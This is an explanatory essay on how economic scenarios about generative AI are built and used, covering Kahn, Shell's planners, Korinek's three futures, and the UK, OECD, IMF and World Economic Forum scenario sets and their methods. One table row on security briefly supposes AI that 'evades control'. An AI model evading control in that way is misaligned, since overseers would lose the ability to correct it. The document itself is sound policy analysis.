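# Scenario Analysis of Generative AI's Economic Effects: How Scenarios Are Built and Used for Strategy

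## What economic scenarios are and why AI calls for them

Scenario analysis is a way of planning for a future that nobody can predict with much confidence. Planners describe several ways events could go, work out what each would mean for them, and check their decisions against all of them. Governments and companies have used the method since the 1950s. In recent years economists have applied it to generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request. The method suits this subject because published estimates of the productivity gain vary widely, and opinions on wages and employment differ at least as much.

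### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one plausible future. People use it to test decisions and do not offer it as a prediction. Scholars in the field have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what the word means, so Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. The definitions overlapped a good deal. A scenario concerns the future and forces outside the planner's control, it is possible and plausible, it takes the form of a story, and it belongs to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. (Most of the definitions came from one tradition of scenario work, which probably makes the agreement look tidier than it is.)

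An example with invented figures helps show how scenarios differ from related methods. Suppose a finance ministry depends heavily on tax from office workers' wages and wants to know how AI might affect that revenue by 2031.

A forecast states what a finance ministry expects to happen, for example that wage-tax revenue in 2031 will be 4 percent below today's, give or take 3 points. Anyone can check it against actual revenue in 2031. A projection calculates what revenue would be if a trend continued, for example if the share of firms using AI kept rising at its recent pace and wages kept responding as they have so far. The ministry is responsible for the arithmetic but doesn't claim that the trend will last.

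In a sensitivity test, the ministry's economists change one number in their model and keep the others fixed. They might assume that AI takes over 20 percent of bookkeeping work instead of 10 and see how much revenue changes. This helps show which assumptions matter, though in a real economy the other numbers would change too. In a stress test, they examine the effects of a deliberately severe shock, which they need not think likely. They might ask whether the state could still pay its pensions if office employment fell by a fifth in two years.

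A scenario describes the whole world in which the ministry would be collecting tax. Two of the five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) show why this is useful. In both, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most work, many new roles appear and the economy booms, so wage tax would probably hold up. In "Transformation Economy", firms push people out of most tasks and the profits largely go overseas. The ministry would then lose wage tax and have trouble making up the loss by taxing profits. Changing one number in a revenue model would probably not reveal the difficulty of taxing profits that have moved abroad.

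### Some economic vocabulary

Economists who study AI usually begin with tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and talks to the auditor. AI may take on one task and leave the others, so a job can change a great deal without disappearing. In automation, AI does a piece of work alone, while in augmentation it makes the person doing the work more productive. Both can happen in the same office at the same time.

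Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital combined. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay; the rest goes to the owners of capital. Output can rise while the labour share falls, a combination that would worry the finance ministry.

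A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Many economists expect AI to be one, but that classification does little to predict when its effects will arrive. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop, that major technical advances have not automatically brought proportional productivity growth. Energy supply, work that machines cannot yet do, and slow-moving organisations all limit the gains.

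### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Insurers deal with risk. They cannot predict which houses will burn next year, but they can use records of past fires to calculate a probability and set a premium. Uncertainty, in the stricter sense, applies when there are no such records to rely on. The Government Office for Science distinguishes it from risk on the grounds that more data and calculation will not resolve it.

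Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that links actions to outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, also includes disagreement about which consequences matter and how much. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel consider doubts about the model and expert disputes over the probabilities more important and harder to handle than uncertainty that probabilities can capture.

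Pierre Wack's experience running scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s illustrates the difference. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled that managers there were used to risking $5 million or $50 million on exploration. They couldn't know what a well held before drilling it, but they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock and familiar ways of spreading the risk. When Wack's team gave them four scenarios for the oil market, they had no comparable tools and did not know what to do with the scenarios.

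AI's economic effects seem hard to forecast, partly because it is unclear how quickly AI systems will become more capable. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length grew from roughly 4 minutes' worth of work in March 2024 to 12 hours' worth in February 2026. People still disagree about whether this rapid growth will last to 2030 and how far it carries over to work outside software.

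Adoption, meaning how widely people use AI for the work it can do, is a separate question from capability. The price of running certain leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent, yet Barhoumi and colleagues report that unclear regulation, compliance costs, habit and distrust still slow adoption by firms. Even if someone knew both capability and adoption in advance, the economic response would remain uncertain. If the tasks that AI cannot do are essential to the rest, enormous productivity in the automated tasks may add only modestly to total growth.

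These unknowns also depend on each other. Write C for a level of capability, A for a level of adoption and E for an economic outcome. The probability of all three together is

P(C, A, E) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(E | C, A)

where the bar means "given". To fill this in, the ministry would need a probability for the capability, one for adoption given that capability, and one for the outcome given both. Experts dispute the first of these. For the last there is hardly any record, since no economy has yet been through it. The chain also loops back on itself: AI that speeds up AI research raises capability again, and investors who expect a boom can push up interest rates before any boom arrives.

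Deep uncertainty still allows some expectations about the future. In all the UK scenarios, even the slow ones, AI is more capable in 2030 than in 2026. Some forecasters assign probabilities to what remains uncertain, though whether they should is disputed. But most institutions working on the question have accepted something close to Barhoumi and colleagues' view that policymakers cannot assume a single "baseline" AI future.

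### Where the method came from

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an Air Force project. At RAND, Herman Kahn wrote stories about nuclear war. According to FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, his book *On Thermonuclear War* worked through how such a war might unfold, how many would die and how the survivors would live and rebuild. The word "scenario" came from the film business. In one account cited by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word, Hollywood's old term for a screenplay, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting.

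Kahn wanted to break analysts' habit of extrapolating from the present. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) wrote that a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. Writing one forces analysts to deal with details they could skip in an abstract discussion. To critics who found scenarios divorced from reality, Kahn replied that they were not predictive devices, and that nobody could be sure what an unknown future would rule out. The reply is fair but a little convenient, since it makes almost any scenario hard to fault. Kahn admitted that scenarios may not help analysts with the possibilities they leave out.

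In 1967 Wack and a colleague at Shell, Ted Newland, took part in a scenario exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, the research centre he had founded. Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack first tried to improve on this with four scenarios. They covered a wide range and each was consistent, but top managers could not use them to make a decision. Wack came to think that putting numbers on obvious unknowns (oil at $20 a barrel, or at $40) helps nobody.

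The planners looked at the countries that would decide how much oil to supply. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran had a reason to want higher prices because its reserves would start to shrink. No major exporter had both plenty of oil and a pressing use for all the money. A supply squeeze was therefore close to certain, though the planners could not be sure when it would come. In September 1972 they showed management a family of scenarios with a disruption in 1975. A second family spelled out what would have to happen for business to carry on as usual. One of these required three miracles: huge oil finds everywhere at once, exporters happy to run down their reserves, and no emergency that called for spare capacity.

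The shock came in the autumn of 1973, with the Arab oil embargo. Shell had prepared for the event but not for its timing.

Wack's own account of the Shell scenarios is more modest than the popular one, which often treats them as a triumph of prediction. Months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Wack concluded that the real task was to change how managers saw the world, and he redesigned the 1973 scenarios to do that. According to a 2013 Harvard Business Review article, scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future.

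*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's archives, argues that Shell also used the scenarios to influence governments and public opinion at a time when oil exporters and environmentalists were arguing that oil was a limited resource. It also argues that management writers later turned the episode into a myth. This account and Wack's can both be true. But Wack was describing his own work twelve years afterwards, and we can't know how Shell would have done in 1973 without scenarios, so the case is weaker evidence of the method's benefits than its fame suggests.

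France had developed a separate approach. The philosopher Gaston Berger revived the word *prospective* in 1957, and Bertrand de Jouvenel coined *futuribles*, for possible futures, in 1960. The state's planning agencies then took up the approach, according to the history published by Futuribles, the association that grew out of their work. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* records Berger's idea as thinking about the future by "imagining it full-blown" instead of deducing it from the present. The aim was to choose a future and then work towards it. Godet (2010), in *Future memories*, writes that the French school cares less about possible futures than about desirable ones, and distinguishes preparing for an expected change from bringing about a desired one. Godet had helped to spread scenario methods but came to regret some of this, because he thought futurists since the early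 1990s had "overdone scenarios and underdone projects".

Kahn, Wack and the French planners would give the finance ministry different advice. Kahn would want its analysts to imagine at length a world with hardly any wage tax. Wack would challenge the minister's belief that wages always keep up with the economy. The French planners would ask what tax system the country wants in 2031 and what it should start doing now. Most of the AI exercises of 2026 are closer to Wack's approach. The Government Office for Science, for instance, deliberately left UK policy out of its scenarios so that officials could use them to test their own policies.

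### Korinek's three futures

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, applied scenario planning to AI in an early and influential paper, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023). The paper started from a disagreement over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had just said that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, but other researchers were sceptical.

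Korinek saw a more basic question behind the argument about dates, namely whether the brain limits how complex a task people can learn to do. If there is no limit, automation will go on as it has since the Industrial Revolution, with machines taking the simpler work and people moving to harder work. If there is a limit, machines will eventually reach it, and people will have no harder work to move to. Korinek built three scenarios around these two possibilities and, with Donghyun Suh, ran them through a standard economic model of automation.

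| Scenario | What AI does | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Automates some cognitive work; displaced workers find more productive jobs | Grows as in past decades | Rise |
| Baseline | Reaches AGI over 20 years | Grows much faster | Rise at first, then collapse as AGI nears |
| Aggressive | Reaches AGI within 5 years | Grows much faster, and sooner | The same collapse, sooner |

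The boom in output and the collapse in wages have the same cause. As long as the economy needs workers for something, labour is scarce, and better machines make each worker more valuable. Once machines can do all the work, labour is no longer scarce, so the number of workers stops limiting output and employers don't have to pay them much. Korinek sees some hope in this, because the change that ruins wages also produces income that a government could use to compensate workers.

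The case for planning for all three scenarios is borrowed from finance, where an investor who cannot tell which asset will do well holds several. Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10 percent, which makes each worth attention but does not show which is most likely. Korinek also urged governments to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against all three. A country has only one tax system, however, so it cannot diversify the way an investor can. A portfolio of policies has to mean measures that work tolerably in every scenario or that can be expanded if needed. Korinek's example is a small basic income that a government could scale up later.

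A bigger limitation is that Korinek's scenarios differ in very little besides whether and when AGI arrives. The model assumes an efficient economy that adopts new technology without much friction. Korinek acknowledged this, citing frictions from regulation, chip shortages and the "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest or judge, that society may want to keep for humans. The IMF workshop of December 2025, which Korinek helped to organise, instead used two scenarios that both assume rapid progress in capability but differ in how fast AI spreads. Barhoumi and colleagues also report that parts of the technology industry now regard 8 to 10 years to AGI as a conservative estimate. By that measure, the 20-year path that Korinek called the baseline in 2023 is slow.

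### The steps of an exercise

Exercises differ in detail, and planners often have to go back and redo a step, but the work usually runs in this order:

1. Settle which decision the scenarios are for and how far ahead they should look.
2. List the drivers, the factors that shape the outcome, and pick out the critical uncertainties: those that matter greatly and are hard to predict.
3. Combine these into a small set of scenarios, throwing out combinations that contradict themselves.
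4. Turn each scenario into figures for growth and productivity, jobs and wages, market concentration and financial risk.
5. Decide whether to attach probabilities.
6. Test the available strategies in every scenario.
7. Choose signposts, the indicators that show which scenario events are moving towards, and revise the set as AI changes.

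## Choosing the drivers of change

Planners have to decide what outcome they are studying before they can choose drivers. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British officials, therefore starts every project with a "scoping question" that sets the breadth of the subject and how far ahead to look. In one of its examples, on transport, a team that asks about the future of the car will probably miss changes in how people travel without one.

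In the finance ministry's case, the outcome is wage-tax revenue, the date is 2031, and the decision might be whether to start shifting tax from wages to capital. The choice of outcome affects which factors can be treated as drivers. The finance ministry can treat job losses as a driver because employment affects wage tax, but for a labour ministry trying to estimate how many jobs will go, job losses are the outcome.

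The Government Office for Science generally advises looking 10 or 20 years ahead, past the next election. Its own AI scenarios mainly cover the period to 2030, with a few paragraphs on 2040 and a warning that outcomes that far off are much more uncertain. Scenarios that look four or five years ahead are suitable for budgeting, but they probably understate slow effects such as the growth of new occupations.

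### Collecting and ranking candidates

Officials collect candidate drivers from reading, interviews and workshops. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer several rounds of questionnaires. In horizon scanning, a team gathers early signs of change. A workshop of six or more people then goes through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental changes, so that no category is forgotten. The Government Office for Science asks participants to say which way each driver is heading. For example, "Sustained economic growth in China" is clearer than "The Economy".

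The list of drivers depends heavily on who makes it. More than 70 experts contributed to the UK's original AI scenarios in 2023. For the 2026 revision, the Government Office for Science rewrote the evidence using desk research, workshops with 13 government bodies and outside peer review. For the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) report *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. They asked what AI would be able to do in 2030, but not about wages, which were probably outside the specialists' expertise.

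Workshop participants then place each driver on a grid.

| | Course fairly certain | Course uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **More important** | Act on it now | Build scenarios around it |
| **Less important** | Set it aside | Keep track of it |

Drivers that are both important and uncertain are called critical uncertainties. A driver's uncertainty is different from its likelihood. If experts give a new law a 95 percent chance of passing, the ministry is hardly uncertain about it and should plan for it. A law with a 50 percent chance is less likely to pass but much more uncertain.

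All this depends on judgement, and two people may put a driver in the same spot for different reasons. A ministry with a revenue model can check their views on importance by running the model at the low and high ends of each driver's range, with the other drivers at middle values, and comparing how much revenue changes. But some drivers matter mainly in combination, so a ministry that ranks them one at a time may wrongly dismiss them. Suppose, with invented figures, that very capable AI alone lowers wage tax revenue by 1 percent because few firms use it, and that wide adoption of today's AI lowers it by 2 percent. Together, they might lower it by 10 percent.

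Many drivers contain both a near-certain trend and an uncertainty. AI capability and adoption will almost certainly both rise by 2030, but nobody knows by how much. Planners can include the trend in every scenario and vary only the uncertain part.

Trends and uncertainties can be hard to tell apart. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the development of the most advanced AI, but it still treats this as a critical uncertainty. In its "Open Frontier" scenario, many companies and countries compete for the lead. This is defensible because a ministry whose plan depends on a few companies dominating ought to know how the plan would fare if they didn't.

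The last task is to define the two ends of each scale. The UK team scored its six critical uncertainties from 1 to 5 and looked for ends that were extreme but still plausible by 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | Lowest score (1) | Highest score (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | Progress speeds up; AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
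| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries control the leading models, and high costs limit access | Many compete for the lead, and everyone can afford the leading models |
| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways and evades control; misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under control; misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life, with a lot of autonomy |
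| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers, and many new roles appear | AI mainly replaces workers, and fewer new roles appear |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry brings conflict and disrupts supply chains | Rivalry persists, but countries agree on shared standards |

A score of 1 is relative to what could plausibly happen, so even the lowest adoption score means widespread use rather than "hardly any AI."

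### Technical progress

The usual measure of technical progress is METR's task length, the time a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete. Hobbs and colleagues used it to quantify four trajectories, starting from the 2025 task length and varying how quickly it doubles. They also scored each trajectory on the OECD's AI capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly human level, on language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking about its own reasoning, learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

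| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Indicator scores in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | 2 to 3 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | 2 to 4 |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | 3 to 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster | Over a month | 4 to 5 |

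The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and the starting scores of 2 or 3 describe AI as it was in late 2024. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledged that the ratings needed updating for 2025 systems.

The "stalls" figure at the bottom of this scale is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By that month, on METR's figures, leading models had reached a task length of 12 hours, so if progress stopped now, AI would still be well above the "stalls" figure. The starting point also affects the scenarios higher on the scale. If task length doubled every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, by mid-2030.

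The growth rate is in dispute. Doubling every seven months means growing about threefold a year, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The test results are also getting harder to interpret. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

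Software is also one of the things AI does best. The figures in Hobbs and colleagues imply that in 2025 AI could handle software tasks of about two hours, but tasks of only about two minutes when it had to navigate real websites. Many of the ministry's taxpayers work on websites and in office programs, so for the ministry's purposes the software figure alone would have overstated what AI could do.

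Technical progress affects productivity by widening the range of tasks that AI can do. Barhoumi and colleagues report that workshop participants thought the share of tasks AI automates probably matters more for growth than how much faster each task gets. Widening the range of tasks also affects employment, since firms can do more without people.

The effects on market structure are mixed. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which few companies can afford. But models that anyone can download match the leading closed ones after about three months. Customers may pay a lot to avoid this lag when progress is fast, though it hardly matters when progress is slow.

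Better AI does not reliably make people more productive, at least at first. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which developers with coding assistants completed tasks at a 26 percent higher rate. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent, although the developers believed they were working faster. Both results come from older systems, so they are better evidence that AI can become more capable without making people more productive than of how the models of late 2026 affect programmers' productivity.

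### Regulation

Regulation has no measure equivalent to task length. Analysts can look at compliance costs, legal liability, occupational licensing or job-protection rules, but they can't combine these into a single number, and none of the three exercises gives regulation its own scale.

Regulation affects each outcome differently, so a single scale from loose to strict would be misleading. Barhoumi and colleagues report that tightly regulated sectors would see slower productivity gains. Licensing, unions and political protection would help older workers keep their jobs, leaving younger ones more exposed. Complicated rules could also strengthen the largest firms, which can best afford to comply. A ministry might therefore want to treat rules about who may do a job separately from rules for AI developers.

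Regulation can affect the technology itself through data centres, which need power, water and permission to build. Hobbs and colleagues mention a project in Chile that stopped temporarily over concerns about its water use.

There is little evidence on how far regulation might go. The Government Office for Science notes that US policy has shifted from prioritising safety to prioritising growth, while most Britons think regulation lags behind the technology. In one of the IMF workshop's scenarios, many countries adopt restrictive AI rules and strong job protection, and in the other there are hardly any regulatory constraints. Neither the workshop nor the other two exercises estimated how much growth would differ under strict and loose rules, so planners have to assume a figure.

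### Social attitudes

What people say about AI in surveys can differ from how they use it, and many evidently use it despite their doubts. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90 percent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even where the AI's advice was rated higher for quality. In another study, people would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were considerably safer than human drivers. Yet ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

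The autonomy organisations give AI may be a better measure of trust. The UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance interfaces increasingly let AI transfer assets and trade, rather than only read and analyse data.

Attitudes affect productivity mainly through adoption. Managers hold back if they doubt a model's reliability or fear for their firm's reputation, and workers may resist. Attitudes also affect employment more directly, since customers who insist on dealing with a person preserve some jobs. The three exercises contain little about how attitudes affect market structure.

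Current use gives a rough lower bound for adoption. According to the Government Office for Science, around one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. If the adopters were of average size, less than a tenth of all employees used AI. The true share is probably higher because large firms adopt more, but adoption could still grow a lot.

Social attitudes and regulation are hard to treat as separate drivers. In the UK's "Slow Burn" scenario, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations decide not to use it. If such a party won an election, it could turn its voters' opposition to AI into law. A team that treated the two drivers as independent could produce a scenario with a hostile public and a permissive government, which is possible for a while, but the team would need to explain why.

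### What the three exercises vary

Hobbs and colleagues vary the pace of AI progress. They treat regulation, economic conditions and public opinion as factors that might speed it up or slow it down, and their scenarios do not follow the effects on firms and workers. That is reasonable for a paper about AI capabilities, but it leaves out most of what the finance ministry wants to know. The OECD (2026) has since linked the capability indicators to occupations in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, but it recognises that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

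The overall pace of AI progress also doesn't show which abilities are improving. Hobbs and colleagues address this with variants in which some abilities get ahead of others. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, AI becomes very good at computer work but makes little progress with physical tasks. A bookkeeper would have much more to worry about than a bricklayer, though the general pace of progress is the same as in the main "continues" scenario.

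According to Barhoumi and colleagues, the organisers of the IMF's December 2025 workshop assumed that AI would reach the level of human experts within five years. This timetable came from the heads of leading AI companies and was much faster than the median economic forecast. The assumption let participants discuss how the technology would spread instead of whether it would work. About 50 people, most of them IMF staff, worked in six groups. In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, AI spreads slowly and unevenly, while in "runaway diffusion" it spreads fast and almost everywhere. Each group first worked out the effects with no change in policy, then discussed how governments might respond.

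The workshop could not show what happens if AI progress disappoints. It also treated diffusion as one driver, though it combines several. In the baseline scenario, regulation, public resistance, poor infrastructure and lack of skills all slow diffusion, and investors begin to lose confidence in 2027. If growth is lower in that scenario than in the runaway one, we can't tell which of these factors is responsible. A government would want to know, because it would respond differently to a weak power grid than to a frightened public.

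The treatment of policy is also difficult to reconcile across the exercise. In the first session, the groups had to assume no new policy, but the baseline scenario already has many countries passing restrictive AI rules and enforcing strong job protection.

The UK set is the broadest of the three. It originally included labour displacement as part of adoption. The two were separated in 2026, after comments from peer reviewers, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. This was an improvement because it makes room for futures such as "Augmented Growth", in which firms use AI widely and most people stay in work.

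### When an outcome is treated as a driver

Separating labour displacement from adoption created another problem, however, because displacement is largely a result of the other drivers. The Government Office for Science says in its glossary that the axes should be independent, but in its notes on the evidence it says that more capable AI, more secure AI and wider adoption are all likely to increase displacement.

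The revision of the "Transformation Economy" scenario shows the difficulty of choosing drivers. The team settled the outcome first and then adjusted the cause to fit it. It raised adoption from 3 to 5 because the job losses in the scenario would require many firms to adopt AI.

The point is easier to see in symbols. Let D be job displacement and write

D = f(C, A, S, N)

where C is capability, A is adoption, S is how far AI replaces people instead of helping them, and N is how much new work appears. A team can choose C, A, S and N, and D follows from them. If it chooses D as well, it has made five choices where only four are free. Unless the numbers happen to agree, one of them has to give way.

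S and N would make better drivers than D, and there is some evidence on both. The Government Office for Science cites data from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, where 79 percent of conversations involved automation and 21 percent augmentation. Managers and government officials do work that needs more judgement, and AI tends to help them more than replace them. New work depends partly on demand. If AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that firms keep hiring. But if enough workers lose their wages, people buy less of everything.

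The IMF workshop had a similar problem. The description of runaway diffusion already included AI displacing many jobs, so when participants concluded that rapid diffusion leads to broad job displacement, they were partly repeating an assumption.

The finance ministry can still set job losses by hand. It wants to know what would happen to tax revenue, and assuming that a tenth of office jobs disappear is a good way to test that. But the ministry can't use the scenario as evidence that the jobs will disappear.

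The right drivers also depend on the user. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK set, it kept only the three scenarios with advanced AI and concentrated on questions such as whether the health service would build its own AI or buy it. This seems sensible for a department worried about depending on foreign suppliers, but it leaves the department unable to test its plans against slower AI progress.

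### Leaving government policy out

Leaving UK policy out of the UK scenarios avoids counting the same policy twice. If a scenario already included a large retraining scheme, officials using it to test such a scheme would be adding a second one. Because the scenarios assume no new UK policy, departments can compare several proposals from the same starting point.

Leaving out a government response makes the scenarios less realistic. In "Take-Off", unemployment rises above recession levels and the British government does nothing. A real government would almost certainly respond, and might well have acted earlier. The scenarios are therefore better at showing what pressures a policy would face than what the country would be like in 2030. The Government Office for Science says that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

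The scenarios still include plenty of other policy. In "Slow Burn", worries about legal liability hold back adoption, and in "Take-Off" the US government controls access to the most advanced AI. Broadly, the team left out only the policy that British ministers could change. Other users would have to choose differently. A bank in London, for example, should include UK regulation as a driver in its scenarios because it has no control over it.

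The Government Office for Science says that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads to significant government intervention. Because its scenarios exclude such intervention, they also leave out one of the ways social attitudes might matter most. A department that wants to plan for a public backlash strong enough to change the law will have to add that to the scenarios itself.

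## Combining drivers into a small set of scenarios

Once a team has chosen its critical uncertainties and set two extremes for each, it has far more possible futures than it can plan for. Two uncertainties give four combinations, five give 32 and ten give 1,024. The finance ministry could perhaps test a tax plan against four or five of them.

The scenarios have to be useful as well as plausible, consistent and different from one another. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists two criteria for usefulness from the foresight literature: each scenario should be relevant to the decision and should challenge what the organisation expects. The second criterion can conflict with plausibility, because the scenario that challenges an organisation most is often the one its staff find least plausible.

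Planners commonly use one of four methods.

| Method | Inputs | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | One driver | Pick several levels and work out what follows from each | Three to five scenarios in order | Everything else moves in step with the driver |
| Two-by-two grid | Two drivers with two ends each | Cross them and write a story for each corner | Four scenarios | Other drivers slip into the stories unexamined |
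| Morphological analysis | Several drivers with two or more states each | List every combination, reject those with clashing states, choose among the rest | A shortlist, then a handful | A few debatable rejections remove many futures |
| Cross-impact balances | Several drivers, plus a score for each influence of one on another | Keep the combinations in which every driver is where the others push it | As many as pass, sometimes none | The scores look more exact than the judgements behind them |

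### A ladder on one driver

The OECD's four trajectories vary one input, the pace of AI progress, from stalled to accelerating. Korinek's three futures nearly do the same. Changing only one input makes scenarios easy to explain and to run through an economic model.

The UK Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It suggests that departments can use these three capability levels to write narrower scenarios of their own.

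Planners who use a capability ladder still have to assume something about adoption and job losses at each level. The UK scores for labour displacement, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest that capability, adoption and job losses do not all rise together. The two scenarios with slow progress score 1 and 3, and the two in which progress continues score 2 and 4. AI therefore displaces more workers in "Open Frontier", where progress slows, than in "Augmented Growth", where AI can do most of what a remote worker does. A ministry that used only a ladder would probably never consider that weaker AI might reduce its wage tax revenue more than stronger AI would.

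Readers also tend to take the middle of three levels for the forecast. Korinek called the middle one "baseline", which can't have helped.

### The two-by-two grid

A second driver lets planners separate some of these cases. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a typical grid, which the Forum built with chief strategy officers and other experts. One axis is AI advancement, or how fast AI becomes more capable and autonomous. The other is workforce readiness, or how many workers have the skills for an economy built around AI.

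| | Limited readiness | Widespread readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI advancement** | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment soars | Supercharged Progress: many jobs disappear, but new ones grow fast, often directing teams of AI agents |
| **Incremental AI advancement** | Stalled Progress: a few firms gain, while most lack the skills to use AI well | Co-Pilot Economy: people and AI work together, and productivity rises steadily |

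The stories include many details that neither axis covers. In "Supercharged Progress", competition from open models keeps AI cheap. In "The Age of Displacement", a handful of companies control the leading models and determine what automation costs. On the axes, these two futures differ only in workers' skills, but in the stories they also differ in market structure. A minister who compared them might credit training with preventing mass unemployment, when competition could also have contributed.

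The set has similar gaps for investment and regulation. An "AI bubble" bursts in "Co-Pilot Economy" and AI companies' valuations fall in "Stalled Progress", but progress is slow in both, so a bank using this set couldn't examine a crash during rapid progress. The four scenarios also don't include one that combines fast progress with strict rules that hold. In "The Age of Displacement", some governments try to restrict automation but fail because of competition.

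It is hard for a company to tell where the world is on the readiness axis because, as the World Economic Forum notes, no standard global measure of AI literacy exists. Readiness also depends partly on how fast AI advances, since skills go out of date sooner when the technology changes quickly. "Supercharged Progress" needs a radical redesign of education that has already produced results by 2030. That may be possible, but the grid method produces a scenario for each of its four corners and has no step for checking whether each one could happen.

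Still, executives can remember four scenarios. The grid is probably good enough for a company with two main concerns, but much less so for a ministry with six.

### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, planners keep more drivers and focus on ruling out combinations. For the original *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a team at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. The team gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which it admitted was "an unrealistically binary simplification". This produced 2^5 = 32 combinations.

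The team then compared each end of every scale with the ends of the others, looking for pairs that could not plausibly go together. Suppose it had rejected low capability with high use. The other three uncertainties could still go either way, so rejecting that pair would remove 2^3 = 8 combinations, a quarter of the list. The actual checks left 13 combinations. Experts voted on these to help the team pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. The writers then restored the detail that the two-ended scales had removed. For example, the scenario "AI 'Wild West'" ended up with a middling capability score of 3.

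Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 40 pairs of outcomes to check for consistency. Rejecting just four pairs can cut the 32 possible combinations to 13, depending on which four are rejected. Two careful teams that disagreed about a single pair could therefore end up with noticeably different shortlists.

GO-Science also left out any largely benign scenario, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios exclude. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

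For the 2026 update, the team kept the same general method but split labour displacement from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. Using only the two ends of each uncertainty would give 2^6 = 64 combinations, while using every position on a five-point scale would give 5^6 = 15,625, too many to compare by hand. The team rewrote all its scenarios, reusing many of the old themes, and added "Augmented Growth" to balance the risks with some opportunities.

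| Scenario | Capability | Model access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

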